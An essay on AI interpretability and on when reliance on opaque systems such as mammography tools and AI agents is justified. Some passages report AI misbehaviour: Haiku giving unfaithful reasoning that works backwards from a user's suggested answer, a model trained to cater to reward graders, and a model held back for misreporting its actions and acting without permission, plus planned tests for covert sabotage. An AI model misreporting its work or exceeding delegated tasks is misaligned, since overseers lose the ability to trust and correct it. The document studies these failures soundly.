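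Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku a medical case. A woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests. When asked which one other symptom to check for, Haiku answered "visual disturbances". The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active, and their strongest inputs came from the pregnancy and then the blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku's top suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits those disorders.

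This is close to what the radiologist wanted and couldn't get from a bare mark on a scan. A doctor who learned that mainly the pregnancy and the blood pressure had led the model toward preeclampsia could compare those reasons with her own. But the case had textbook symptoms, and Lindsey and colleagues warn against taking it as a reason to trust medical answers without an expert. In a more complicated case, the model appeared to use many rules of thumb at once, some clinically sounder than others.

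### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

An addition problem gives the clearest example of a gap between a model's words and its internals. When asked for 36 + 59, Haiku answers 95, and the attribution graph shows two main parallel routes to that answer.

One route estimates the sum. Features for adding something near 57 feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other route computes only the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 feeds into one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither route gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

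The last-digit feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and Haiku uses it in some surprising places, such as lists of academic references. There it helps predict the year of a journal volume, because that year depends on the volume number and the year the journal began. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The new year ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does, which is expected if the researchers interpreted the feature correctly.

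The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before and no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them through a separate process that produced different methods.

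Haiku's account of how it reached the answer is false, but the schoolbook method it describes is still a good justification for believing that 36 + 59 = 95, since anyone can follow the steps and confirm the result. A user who only wants the sum loses nothing by reading it. An unfaithful explanation does more harm when the reader can't check the conclusion independently. If a model ranks April low for a job and cites her lack of management experience, she may indeed lack it, but that doesn't tell Herbert whether it affected the ranking.

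The same method can sometimes reveal an unfaithful chain of thought. In one test, the researchers asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4, but the graph showed that it had got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's written reasoning ended at the new one. In an easier problem that required the square root of 64, Haiku correctly computed 8 whatever the user suggested. The same model can therefore write faithful reasoning for one problem and unfaithful reasoning for another, and readers may not be able to tell which is which from the wording.

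### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues obtained what they call satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. Even in those cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. They also simplified the graphs considerably by dropping weak connections and grouping related features by hand.

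The method doesn't explain some important parts of the model's computation, including its *attention*, which determines what information moves from earlier words to later ones. In the cosine example, the method can show that Haiku worked backwards from the user's answer, but not why it used that answer. That reason would matter most to a user who wants to know whether the model tends to flatter people.

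The labels researchers give to features can also be unreliable. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), a history of the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts that different teams mapped the same model and reported different results. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Interventions partly guard against this, because a badly labelled feature is unlikely to change the output in the way its label suggests.

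Finding a mechanism is also stronger evidence than finding none. The Texas experiment is good evidence that Haiku used Texas as an intermediate step. If the researchers had looked for bias against pregnant women and found nothing, that would have been weak evidence that there was none. Lindsey and colleagues likewise think that suspicion should fall only modestly when their method finds no safety problem.

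### Are individual neurons readable after all?

A replacement model only approximates the network that researchers want to understand. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped to popularise the idea of polysemantic neurons, now thinks that researchers mostly don't need one. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that researchers misread the classic examples of polysemantic neurons. The cat-and-car neuron, for instance, seems to detect pointed shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) adds that it also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames.

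Cammarata's main figure comes from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, which treat a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles". About 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the 90% figure depends on how strictly you define "one thing". It isn't directly comparable to the 1.7% of neurons that an earlier project found interpretable, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *I Can See Everything* (2026).

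Other work supports parts of the claim. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that explanations in terms of neurons can be as sparse as explanations in terms of learned features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though this was a fairly easy test because the comparison was with random text.

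In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, so its contribution is the same even though the two uses have little in common. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact.

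If these findings hold up, explaining a model's internals will take less work, because researchers can study the network directly without first training a stand-in. Skipping the stand-in also removes one source of error. But an output depends on many neurons acting together, and labeling each neuron still falls far short of explaining what they did in a particular case.

The number of neurons is itself a serious obstacle to reading a model's internals. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each model must keep active per token so that its prediction error rises by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that the number per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one description per second, a person would need almost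 80 hours to read what those 286,000 neurons did for one token.

(This exaggerates the difficulty of most real questions. Many of those neurons do routine work such as keeping the grammar right, and nobody asking about a diagnosis needs to hear about them.)

### What can interpretability promise?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the ambitious target of having methods by 2027 that could reliably detect most problems in a model, something like an MRI scan for AI. He described a race between interpretability and the growing power of the models. The essay also says that opacity keeps AI out of some uses, such as mortgage decisions, where the law requires explanations, so interpretability could help open them up.

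Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports, and thought its definition of a neuron with one meaning was too loose. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), Nanda worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. The article's example is a neuron for pointed objects that takes part in a plan for world domination when it fires together with one for socks. The example is silly, but harmless-looking parts can indeed combine into something that none of their labels would lead you to expect.

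The largest teams have also changed their aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how the DeepMind team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring the results. A year later, Lindsey reported a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. It now prioritises work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring internal activity for misbehaviour that doesn't show up in the text.

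Lindsey's stated reasons have more to do with urgency than with any belief that full understanding is impossible, since models have done harmful things and someone has to find out why. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, so developers increasingly try to explain particular events by examining the model's internals. But developers have the model's weights and a specialist team, and a hospital that uses the same model over the internet has neither.

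Monitoring doesn't always need an explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier may be the better choice if the only goal is to catch harmful text, even though it is less readable.

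Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think much of the effort spent on mechanistic interpretability is misplaced. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare large models to other complex systems, such as the weather and the brain, whose behaviour doesn't reduce to a few simple mechanisms. They doubt that anyone can compress a terabyte-sized model into something a person can grasp, and they note that years of research had produced little of practical use. They would rather start with high-level patterns across many neurons that correspond to things like honesty, and leave the details for later.

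The objection is strong against understanding a whole model but weaker against explaining single outputs. The Texas and preeclampsia experiments show that a drastically simplified explanation can still predict what an intervention will do. The two approaches also overlap more than the dispute suggests. A group of features for preeclampsia is already a fairly high-level pattern, and Lindsey and colleagues call top-down methods complementary to theirs.

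Marcus Arvan goes further in *'Interpretability' and 'Alignment' Are Fool's Errands* (2025), arguing that the goal is impossible. A language model could have learned any of countless functions that fit everything researchers have observed so far but diverge later, some of them disastrously. On this view, looking inside the model doesn't help, because researchers learn what a component does only by watching it in a limited set of cases. A "Texas" feature might do something quite different under conditions that no one has tried.

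Arvan is right that no finite set of tests can prove what a model will do in every future situation. But the same is true of bridges, medicines and people, and engineers can have good reason to trust a bridge without testing it under every possible load. Researchers can also use interventions to rule out many hypotheses that fit the model's behaviour equally well, such as the hypothesis that Haiku had merely memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. Arvan's argument is mainly about what a model will do next, whereas a patient who asks why the model gave *this* answer is asking about one past computation, which researchers can rerun and alter as often as they like. The argument is a good reason to distrust guarantees, but it doesn't show that the patient can't have an explanation.

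### How much detail makes a reason?

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe a model's mechanisms faithfully. A printout of every multiplication would be complete but would help no one, while any account a doctor could follow in a few minutes has to leave out almost everything. Better tools can make the short account more accurate, but it will still be incomplete.

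An explanation can be good even if it leaves a lot out. "The bridge collapsed because a bolt had rusted through" omits nearly all the physics, but it's a good explanation if a sound bolt would have held. You could apply the same test to a model and say that a short description gives its reason if changing what the description mentions changes the output in the way you would expect. "Haiku suspected preeclampsia" passes, since suppressing the preeclampsia features changed the question it suggested.

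The test is useful, but an explanation can pass it while leaving out most of the cause. Lindsey and colleagues studied another model, which other researchers had deliberately trained to cater to the supposed preferences of the automated graders used in training, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for the graders' preferences, the answer changed to "vegetables", so the explanation "it was trying to please the graders" passes the test. But the graph showed that most of the push towards chocolate came from ordinary cooking features, which training had connected directly to chocolate, so that the model would tend to suggest it in any recipe.

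A radiologist might recall a patient because he noticed something, or because he recalls everyone out of habit. The model seems to have done the equivalent of both at once. Which of the two counts as its reason depends on what you want to know. A developer who wants to stop the model from recommending chocolate has to deal with both routes. Someone worried about hidden goals cares mostly about the weaker one, and a cook only needs to know that the advice wasn't based on what suits the soup.

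(It's also doubtful that a model has motivating reasons in the philosopher's sense, since a feature can cause an output without being a consideration that anyone acts on.)

The right level of detail therefore depends on the question, and a short account is good enough if what it omits wouldn't change the answer to that question. It is hard to know this without examining what was omitted. In the case of the pregnant patient, a doctor might worry that the model also responded to the patient's age, which was in the prompt. The doctor can check this without any interpretability research, by changing the age and asking again. But this only works for influences the doctor thinks of, and looking inside a model is attractive mainly because it might reveal others.

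## What does a justification for relying on an opaque system contain?

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for decades, and its mechanism is still uncertain. They had good reason to rely on both drugs because they had seen how patients responded. Similar evidence might be enough to justify relying on an opaque mammography tool.

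### Treatments that work before anyone knows why

The philosopher Alex London made this argument in 2019, and Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, treat it as the main alternative to demanding an explanation of every output. London compares medicine with structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the causes that matter, such as the loads and the strength of the materials. Doctors know much less about the causes of disease, and plausible theories have often misled them. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not. London argues that in such a field, a careful test of whether something works is better evidence than a theory of why it should. A hospital that rejects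 the more accurate of two models because nobody can explain it will miss some diseases it could have caught.

London asks for more than accuracy before doctors trust a model. He wants regulators to approve a model only for the tasks on which researchers have tested it, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants trials that compare the model with current practice and measure results that matter to patients, followed by regular checks once hospitals are using it.

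The analogy with drugs is good but imperfect, and two differences are reasons to test AI tools more thoroughly than drugs. An AI tool's flag can help a patient only if a radiologist responds to it sensibly, whereas a pill works whatever the doctor thinks of it. A model may also have to process scans from a machine that was not part of the tests, whereas every aspirin tablet contains the same compound. Knowing how the model works would still help with the second problem, because it would suggest which new scans are likely to cause errors.

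Maya Krishnan reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Against Interpretability* (2020). Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination. They can often get those things in other ways. A lender who suspects bias, for instance, can compare refusals and repayments across groups without examining how the model works. The argument is weaker for disagreements like the one between Herbert and the hiring system about April. If he and the system have equally good records, he has little to go on except the system's reasons, unless he learns more about April.

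### Computational reliabilism

Computational reliabilism is an attempt to explain why outside evidence can justify believing an output. Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek developed it in 2018 for computer simulations, and Durán has since extended it to machine learning. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) holds that belief in an output is justified if and only if the output comes from a reliable source. He counts a system as reliable if most of its outputs are true, or at least adequate for the purpose at hand.

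"Reliable" here describes what the system would do across a suitable range of cases, so a good record isn't sufficient. A broken thermometer that always reads 37°C would have an excellent record on a ward where nobody had a fever. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, quote a definition from Durán and Formanek that expresses the contrast with luck as a difference in probability:

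$$P(\text{next results trustworthy}\mid\text{reliable process})>P(\text{next results trustworthy}\mid\text{unreliable process, lucky so far})$$

Their example is a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff may believe that a dose is right because it came from a system that usually gets doses right, even if none of them could reproduce the calculation.

Durán calls the view *externalist* because what justifies the belief lies outside the algorithm's inner workings. Philosophers often use the word for the stronger idea that facts the believer can't cite may justify a belief. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two birdwatchers who both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, but the expert recognises the bird by a reliable process and so has a justified belief, even without being able to describe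 the process in any detail.

A reliance justification requires more than the birdwatcher has, because one person must be able to give it to another. If the mammography tool were reliable but had never been tested, an externalist could say that the radiologist's beliefs were justified, but the radiologist would have nothing to tell the woman. He can use the *reliability indicators* in Durán's theory, which are evidence from outside the model's internals that people can collect, publish and argue about. Durán sorts them into three groups.

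*Technical performance* includes how developers gathered and cleaned the data, how well the model does on cases it wasn't trained on, and whether similar methods have succeeded or failed before. Failures can be very informative, as with Therac-25, a 1980s radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software properly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to stop a software fault from hurting anyone. A hospital could have asked about the testing and the backup without reading the code.

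*Scientific practice* concerns whether people with the relevant expertise built existing knowledge into the system. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers searched for existing drugs that might help using a system called BenevolentAI, which represented known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. It led them to baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Durán imagines a second system that picks the same drug from correlations alone. He argues that researchers shouldn't believe the second system's answer until they have fitted it into what they know about the disease and run clinical trials.

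*Social scrutiny* covers the arguments that follow once other people see the output. After the researchers announced baricitinib, a critic pointed out that it might weaken patients' defences against other viruses, which would be especially dangerous for people with poor immunity. The researchers largely agreed and kept studying the drug with that limit in mind, so the system's answer needed correcting even though it had used sound science.

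Durán acknowledges that he has no general rule for weighing these indicators or for deciding what to do when they conflict. A hospital that follows him will know what evidence to collect, but it will have to decide for itself how much is enough.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation methods can't replace this evidence, because a program that explains an opaque model may itself be opaque and need explaining. They still count transparency as one more indicator of reliability, which seems right. If engineers discovered that a mammography tool was responding to a hospital's logo in the corner of the scan, they would have good reason to distrust it whatever its test results.

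### A network that sorts faces

To show why test results aren't enough, Durán uses a neural network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network scored 0.954 out of 1 on a common measure, which means that if you took one photo at random from each group, it would rank the supposed criminal higher about 95% of the time.

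To check that the network wasn't just memorising photos, Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. They also considered lighting, camera angle and clothing. The network looked good by the first group of indicators.

Durán thinks nobody would be justified in believing on this basis that someone is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network has no connection with anything lawyers, psychologists or criminologists know about crime.

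Durán doubts that the network would still be right about 95% of the time on a larger and more varied set of faces. If it were, a defender could call it reliable by Durán's own definition, but a test only measures agreement with the labels. These labels recorded convictions and warrants, so a network that matched them perfectly might have learned which faces police and judges treat with suspicion. Deciding whether the labels are the truth you care about takes knowledge from outside the test, so interpreting Durán's first group of indicators requires the second and third.

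Durán also uses the case to argue against transparency. He argues that pointing to the features the network used can't justify believing its output, because those features produced the output. This is correct, but an explanation could still do a lot to *undermine* the belief. If Wu and Zhang told a judge that the network had based its output on the curve of the defendant's mouth, a sensible judge would ignore the output. Durán concedes something close to this in a note.

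### What the people using a tool need to know

Theunissen and Browning think computational reliabilism is essential for developers but focuses too much on the laboratory. A doctor also needs to know how a tool fits into her own practice and why she should trust the people who designed and installed it. They call an account of this an *institutional explanation*. It describes what the developers wanted the tool to do, how clinicians shaped the design, what assumptions are built in, and how often the tool will be retested.

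The main example is a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, which doctors found absurd because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and with that treatment they survived more often than other patients. The prediction was accurate for patients who received the usual care, but using it to decide who could safely go without that care would have been disastrous.

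A list of the most important features would have been little help here, since it would have shown that asthma lowered the score, which was already the puzzle. The doctors needed one sentence explaining that the predictions assume each patient gets the treatment that patients like her normally get, and they couldn't have learned that from an accuracy figure either.

The example also shows a limit of institutional explanations, because a developer can only disclose an assumption that someone has noticed. The researchers who described the asthma case preferred models they could read and correct, and such patterns are easier to spot in a readable model. An internal explanation can therefore help people write a better reliance justification.

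Theunissen and Browning also describe a cancer patient whose doctors pressed her to have another round of chemotherapy because a system predicted that the treatment would make her cancer less likely to return. The doctors couldn't say how developers had trained the system, which cancers it predicted best, or when anyone had last evaluated it. The prediction may well have been good, but the doctors had no reliance justification to give her.

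An institutional explanation can be marketing. A company that describes its "extensive collaboration with clinicians" has told a hospital very little. Test results, dates and the testers' names are more useful because somebody can check them.

### Adopting, delegating and accepting

The chemotherapy system shows why it matters what someone is relying on. A hospital *adopts* a mammography tool when it installs it. The hospital *delegates* a class of tasks when it decides, say, that only one radiologist has to read the scans the tool scores as low-risk. A radiologist *accepts an output* when he recalls a woman because the tool flagged her scan.

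To justify adopting a tool, a hospital needs evidence that the tool improves on current practice for patients like its own, and that the hospital can monitor the tool and withdraw it if necessary. A system can meet this standard and still be a poor choice for many specific jobs.

Delegation requires evidence of how the system performs on that kind of task with the supervision it will actually get. A tool that is useful as a second reader, because it catches things people overlook, may be much too weak to read alone. The hospital also has to consider how serious the mistakes would be and whether anyone would find them in time.

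Whether to accept a single output depends on the case. The radiologist needs some reason to think this scan resembles those in the tests, and he needs to combine the flag with whatever else he knows about the woman. He also has to consider the consequences of being wrong, which can matter more than how likely the flag is to be right.

### Acting on a flag that is probably wrong

Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose that 1% of the women who come for screening have breast cancer. The tool flags 90% of the scans that show cancer (its *sensitivity*) and leaves 95% of the others unflagged (its *specificity*). For 10,000 women, that gives:

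| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged women have cancer:

$$P(\text{cancer}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{90}{585}\approx 15.4\%$$

So about 85% of the tool's flags are wrong, mainly because it checks so many healthy women.

Now suppose that catching a cancer is worth 20 units of benefit and a needless recall costs 1 unit in worry, time and money. If $p$ is the probability of cancer, recalling the woman does more good than harm on average when

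$$20p>1\times(1-p),\quad\text{that is, when } p>\tfrac{1}{21}\approx4.8\%$$

Since 15.4% is well above 4.8%, the radiologist is justified in acting on the flag even though it is probably wrong. He shouldn't believe that the patient has cancer, but he doesn't need to believe it to act on the flag.

This causes some trouble for computational reliabilism, which is a theory about believing outputs. The tool classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 scans correctly, so most of its outputs are true and it counts as reliable. But anyone who took each flag to mean "this woman has cancer" would usually be mistaken. The flags are a good source of belief only if people read them as "cancer is much more likely here than in most women", so a hospital has to tell its radiologists to read them that way.

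The calculation also leaves something out. The radiologist in the original example had looked at the scan first and found nothing he would act on, which is evidence that there is no cancer. Suppose (inventing more numbers) that he finds nothing in 25% of scans with cancer and in 95% of scans without it, and that his mistakes are independent of the tool's. He would then pass about 22.5 of the 90 flagged cancers and about 470 of the 495 false flags. Among flagged scans that he had passed, the chance of cancer is

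$$\frac{22.5}{22.5+470}\approx4.6\%$$

which is just *below* the threshold. Whether to recall her now depends on his second look, which left him unsure and so probably pushes the figure up again. A hospital could replace this guesswork by recording how flags turn out when its radiologists initially disagreed with them. Overall accuracy, however carefully someone measured it, doesn't answer that question.

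### Testing radiologists and AI together

The invented numbers describe a tool by itself, but in practice a radiologist uses the tool to examine patients. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it threatens two purposes: ensuring that a model works beyond the data it was developed on, and helping clinicians and models make good decisions together. Researchers can test the second directly by comparing clinicians who have the model with clinicians who don't.

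Gommers and colleagues published the full results of such a trial in *The Lancet* in January 2026. About 106,000 Swedish women were randomly assigned to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas and gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the ordinary screening group, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings.

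Detecting more cancers at screening isn't always a benefit, because some tumours would never have caused harm. Researchers therefore also count cancers found between screenings, many of which are dangerous ones that screening missed. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it may have been due to chance.

This is still very good evidence for adopting such a system and for letting it choose between one reader and two. The trial obtained this result without anyone having to explain any of the software's flags. The evidence also partly answers the philosopher Stefan Buijsman's objection that a model's accuracy doesn't automatically carry over to the decisions people make with it, since the trial measured what radiologists achieved with the software.

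However, the result depends on how the software was used as well as on the software itself. The radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed dismissed most of the marks they disagreed with, and a department like that might gain much less from the same software. A radiologist also can't determine from the trial whether to believe a particular mark.

### When nobody reviews the outputs

A radiologist sees each flag before anything happens to the patient, but an AI *agent*, a system that carries out a task in many steps by itself, may work for hours without anyone looking. An agent asked to sort out a year of a company's invoices overnight makes thousands of small decisions about which records match, which supplier to email and which payments to send. Nobody accepts these outputs one at a time, so nobody is ever in a position to have good reason to accept a particular one.

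An accountant can check the finished accounts in the morning and accept or reject them, but she can't reject a payment that has already gone out. For anything the agent does before she arrives, the company can only justify its decision to adopt the agent and delegate this kind of work to it.

A company that relies on an agent for long tasks needs results from whole tasks of similar length as evidence. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 200 steps without a mistake only about 82% of the time. The actual success rate may be higher, because agents can notice and repair their own mistakes. The company also needs limits on what the agent is allowed to do, a record of what it did, and a way to stop it.

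Developers have begun to write justifications of this kind, called *safety cases*, which argue from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use under particular conditions. Engineers in fields like nuclear power have long used them. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before release.

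The support for the argument changes between research and practical use. During research, OpenAI is less certain that a model will behave as intended, so it depends mostly on monitoring the model and isolating it from the internet. Once people use the model for practical work, the company has to depend more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding software. It uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, others may still prevent harm.

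A justification means more if its author sometimes concludes that reliance is *not* justified. For example, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and that it would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. Both faults are especially bad in an agent that works unsupervised, because people can't trust its account of its own work and it goes beyond the tasks they delegated to it.

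A developer is still judging its own product, which it wants to sell. OpenAI has therefore invited outside assessors, though Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, complains that they have less access than the company's chief executive had promised. One of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims about whether models might secretly work against their developers:

- Training did not reward such behaviour.
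- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's employees were using them.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Assessors can investigate the first three mostly from training records, tests and logs. The fourth depends on whether anyone can read a model's reasoning, a long-standing problem in explaining how models reach their outputs. A safety case can therefore justify relying on a model and still need some understanding of its internals to succeed. It will be weaker if models stop producing written reasoning.

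### Does a reliable belief justify an action?

Smart and colleagues accept that a reliable process can justify believing a model's output, so they think many demands for explainability are misplaced. But they deny that reliability is enough when the output affects someone's life. Courts, banks and hospitals have to make decisions that people can challenge, and someone has to answer for them. A prisoner with a high risk score from COMPAS can't tell the model about extenuating circumstances, and scores that are usually accurate for 10,000 prisoners don't explain why *he* would reoffend.

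The conclusion is right, but opacity isn't the main reason for it. The three-rule model that Rudin compares with COMPAS is fully readable, and it can't take account of extenuating circumstances either. A prisoner can introduce new facts only if a person has the authority to listen and change the decision. Smart and colleagues recommend something close to this when they call for carefully designed human processes to surround the model as a moral "wrapper". Their argument therefore shows that a justification for reliance must include more than reliability, but not that it must include an internal explanation.

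Durán and Jongsma partly agree. They argue that justified belief in a result is necessary but not sufficient for acting on it. In their example, an algorithm detects a raised risk of a life-threatening infection in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately to be safe, while another thinks it safer to wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both believe the algorithm, and its reliability doesn't determine which of them is right.

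The same is true of the recalled woman. The threshold of 4.8% came from valuing a caught cancer at 20 times the cost of a needless recall. If she valued it at only 5 times, perhaps because an earlier false alarm had been miserable for her, the threshold would be 1/6, or about 16.7%, and a flag with a 15.4% chance of cancer would no longer justify recalling her. The tool would be exactly as reliable as before. Someone chose the 20, and a justification that leaves out who chose it and why is incomplete. (What a hospital owes her by way of explanation is a separate matter.)

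### What to put in writing

A written reliance justification should state:

- which version of which system it covers, and whether it supports adopting the system, delegating a class of tasks to it or accepting one output;
- the patients, equipment and tasks for which it holds, and the known exceptions;
- what an output means, including assumptions such as "with the usual treatment";
- how often the system makes each kind of mistake, who measured this, and what they treated as the correct answer;
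- how well people decide with the system compared with how they decided before;
- what experts and critics outside the development team have found;
- how much weight each kind of mistake received, and who decided this;
- for a single output, why this case resembles the tested ones and what other evidence there was;
- for unsupervised work, what the system may do, who can stop it and which actions nobody can undo;
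- who answers for the decision, how someone can challenge it, when the next test is due, and what result would end the reliance.

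## When does a good track record fail to justify relying on an output?

A hospital that has tested its mammography tool knows how often the tool is wrong over thousands of scans. The radiologist has only one scan in front of him, and the figure for all scans may be a poor guide to it. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, which takes 5% of its mammograms. On images from this scanner the tool still flags 90% of cancers, but it leaves only 80% of healthy women unflagged instead of 95%. If 1% of women have cancer, as before, 200,000 screenings look like this:

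| | Women | Flags with cancer | Flags without cancer | Chance of cancer given a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanners | 190,000 | 1,710 | 9,405 | 15.4% |
| New scanner | 10,000 | 90 | 1,980 | 4.3% |
| All scanners | 200,000 | 1,800 | 11,385 | 13.7% |

Overall specificity falls only from 95% to about 94.3%, a change hardly anyone would notice in an annual report. But a flag from the new scanner now means a 4.3% chance of cancer, which is below the 4.8% at which a recall does more good than harm. Recalling women because of these flags alone therefore does slightly more harm than good, even though the tool's overall record is still excellent.

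### Which record counts?

The same flag belongs to many groups of cases, such as all the tool's flags, flags from the new scanner, and flags on women in their forties. Each group has its own error rate, and the tool's record doesn't determine which rate the radiologist should use. Statisticians call this the *reference class problem*.

Epistemologists call this difficulty the *generality problem*, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman used in 1998 to argue against reliabilism, the general view behind computational reliabilism. You can describe any process broadly ("reading mammograms with this software") or narrowly ("reading images from the new scanner with this software"), and it may be reliable under one description but not the other. Computational reliabilism has the same problem, because "a reliable algorithm" always means reliable over some range of cases. The narrowest description covers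 only this one flag, so its success rate is either 0% or 100%, and nobody knows which until the biopsy.

The narrowest group with enough data is the obvious one to use, but narrowing the group quickly leaves too little data. A hospital that screens 10,000 women a year would see about 104 flags from the new scanner, of which four or five would be cancers. Four cancers in 104 flags are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 10%, so after a year the hospital still wouldn't know whether these flags justify a recall.

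Someone also has to decide which differences between scans matter. People know enough about x-rays to be confident that the day of the week makes no difference, so nobody would keep a separate record for scans taken on Tuesdays. Choosing which scans to group together therefore takes some understanding of what causes errors. An error rate alone never provides that understanding, but knowledge of scanners and patients may be enough, even without any knowledge of the network's internals.

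### Shifts and shortcuts

The new scanner is a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases people tested a system on and the cases they use it on. Huang and Grote explain that a model's error rate on test data is a good estimate of its error rate in practice if the test set is large enough and both sets of cases come from the same probability distribution. Under these conditions, the estimate is equally good whether or not anyone understands the model. The second condition often fails because hospitals' equipment and patients change.

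A shift does the most damage when a model has learned a *shortcut*, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no stable connection to it. If a hospital sends its sickest patients to one x-ray machine, a network can predict illness by recognising the machine. More testing at the same hospital won't reveal this, because the test images contain the same shortcut.

Such failures can also have causes other than shortcuts, and it can be hard to establish what went wrong. Doboszewski and Elder describe a model that learned to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe from a single galaxy, with an error of about 10%. It failed on galaxies from a different simulation, and a model trained on the second simulation failed on the first. The two simulations may differ too much for a model trained on one to work on the other, but because the network is opaque, it's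 hard to tell what it had learned.

### The Epic sepsis model

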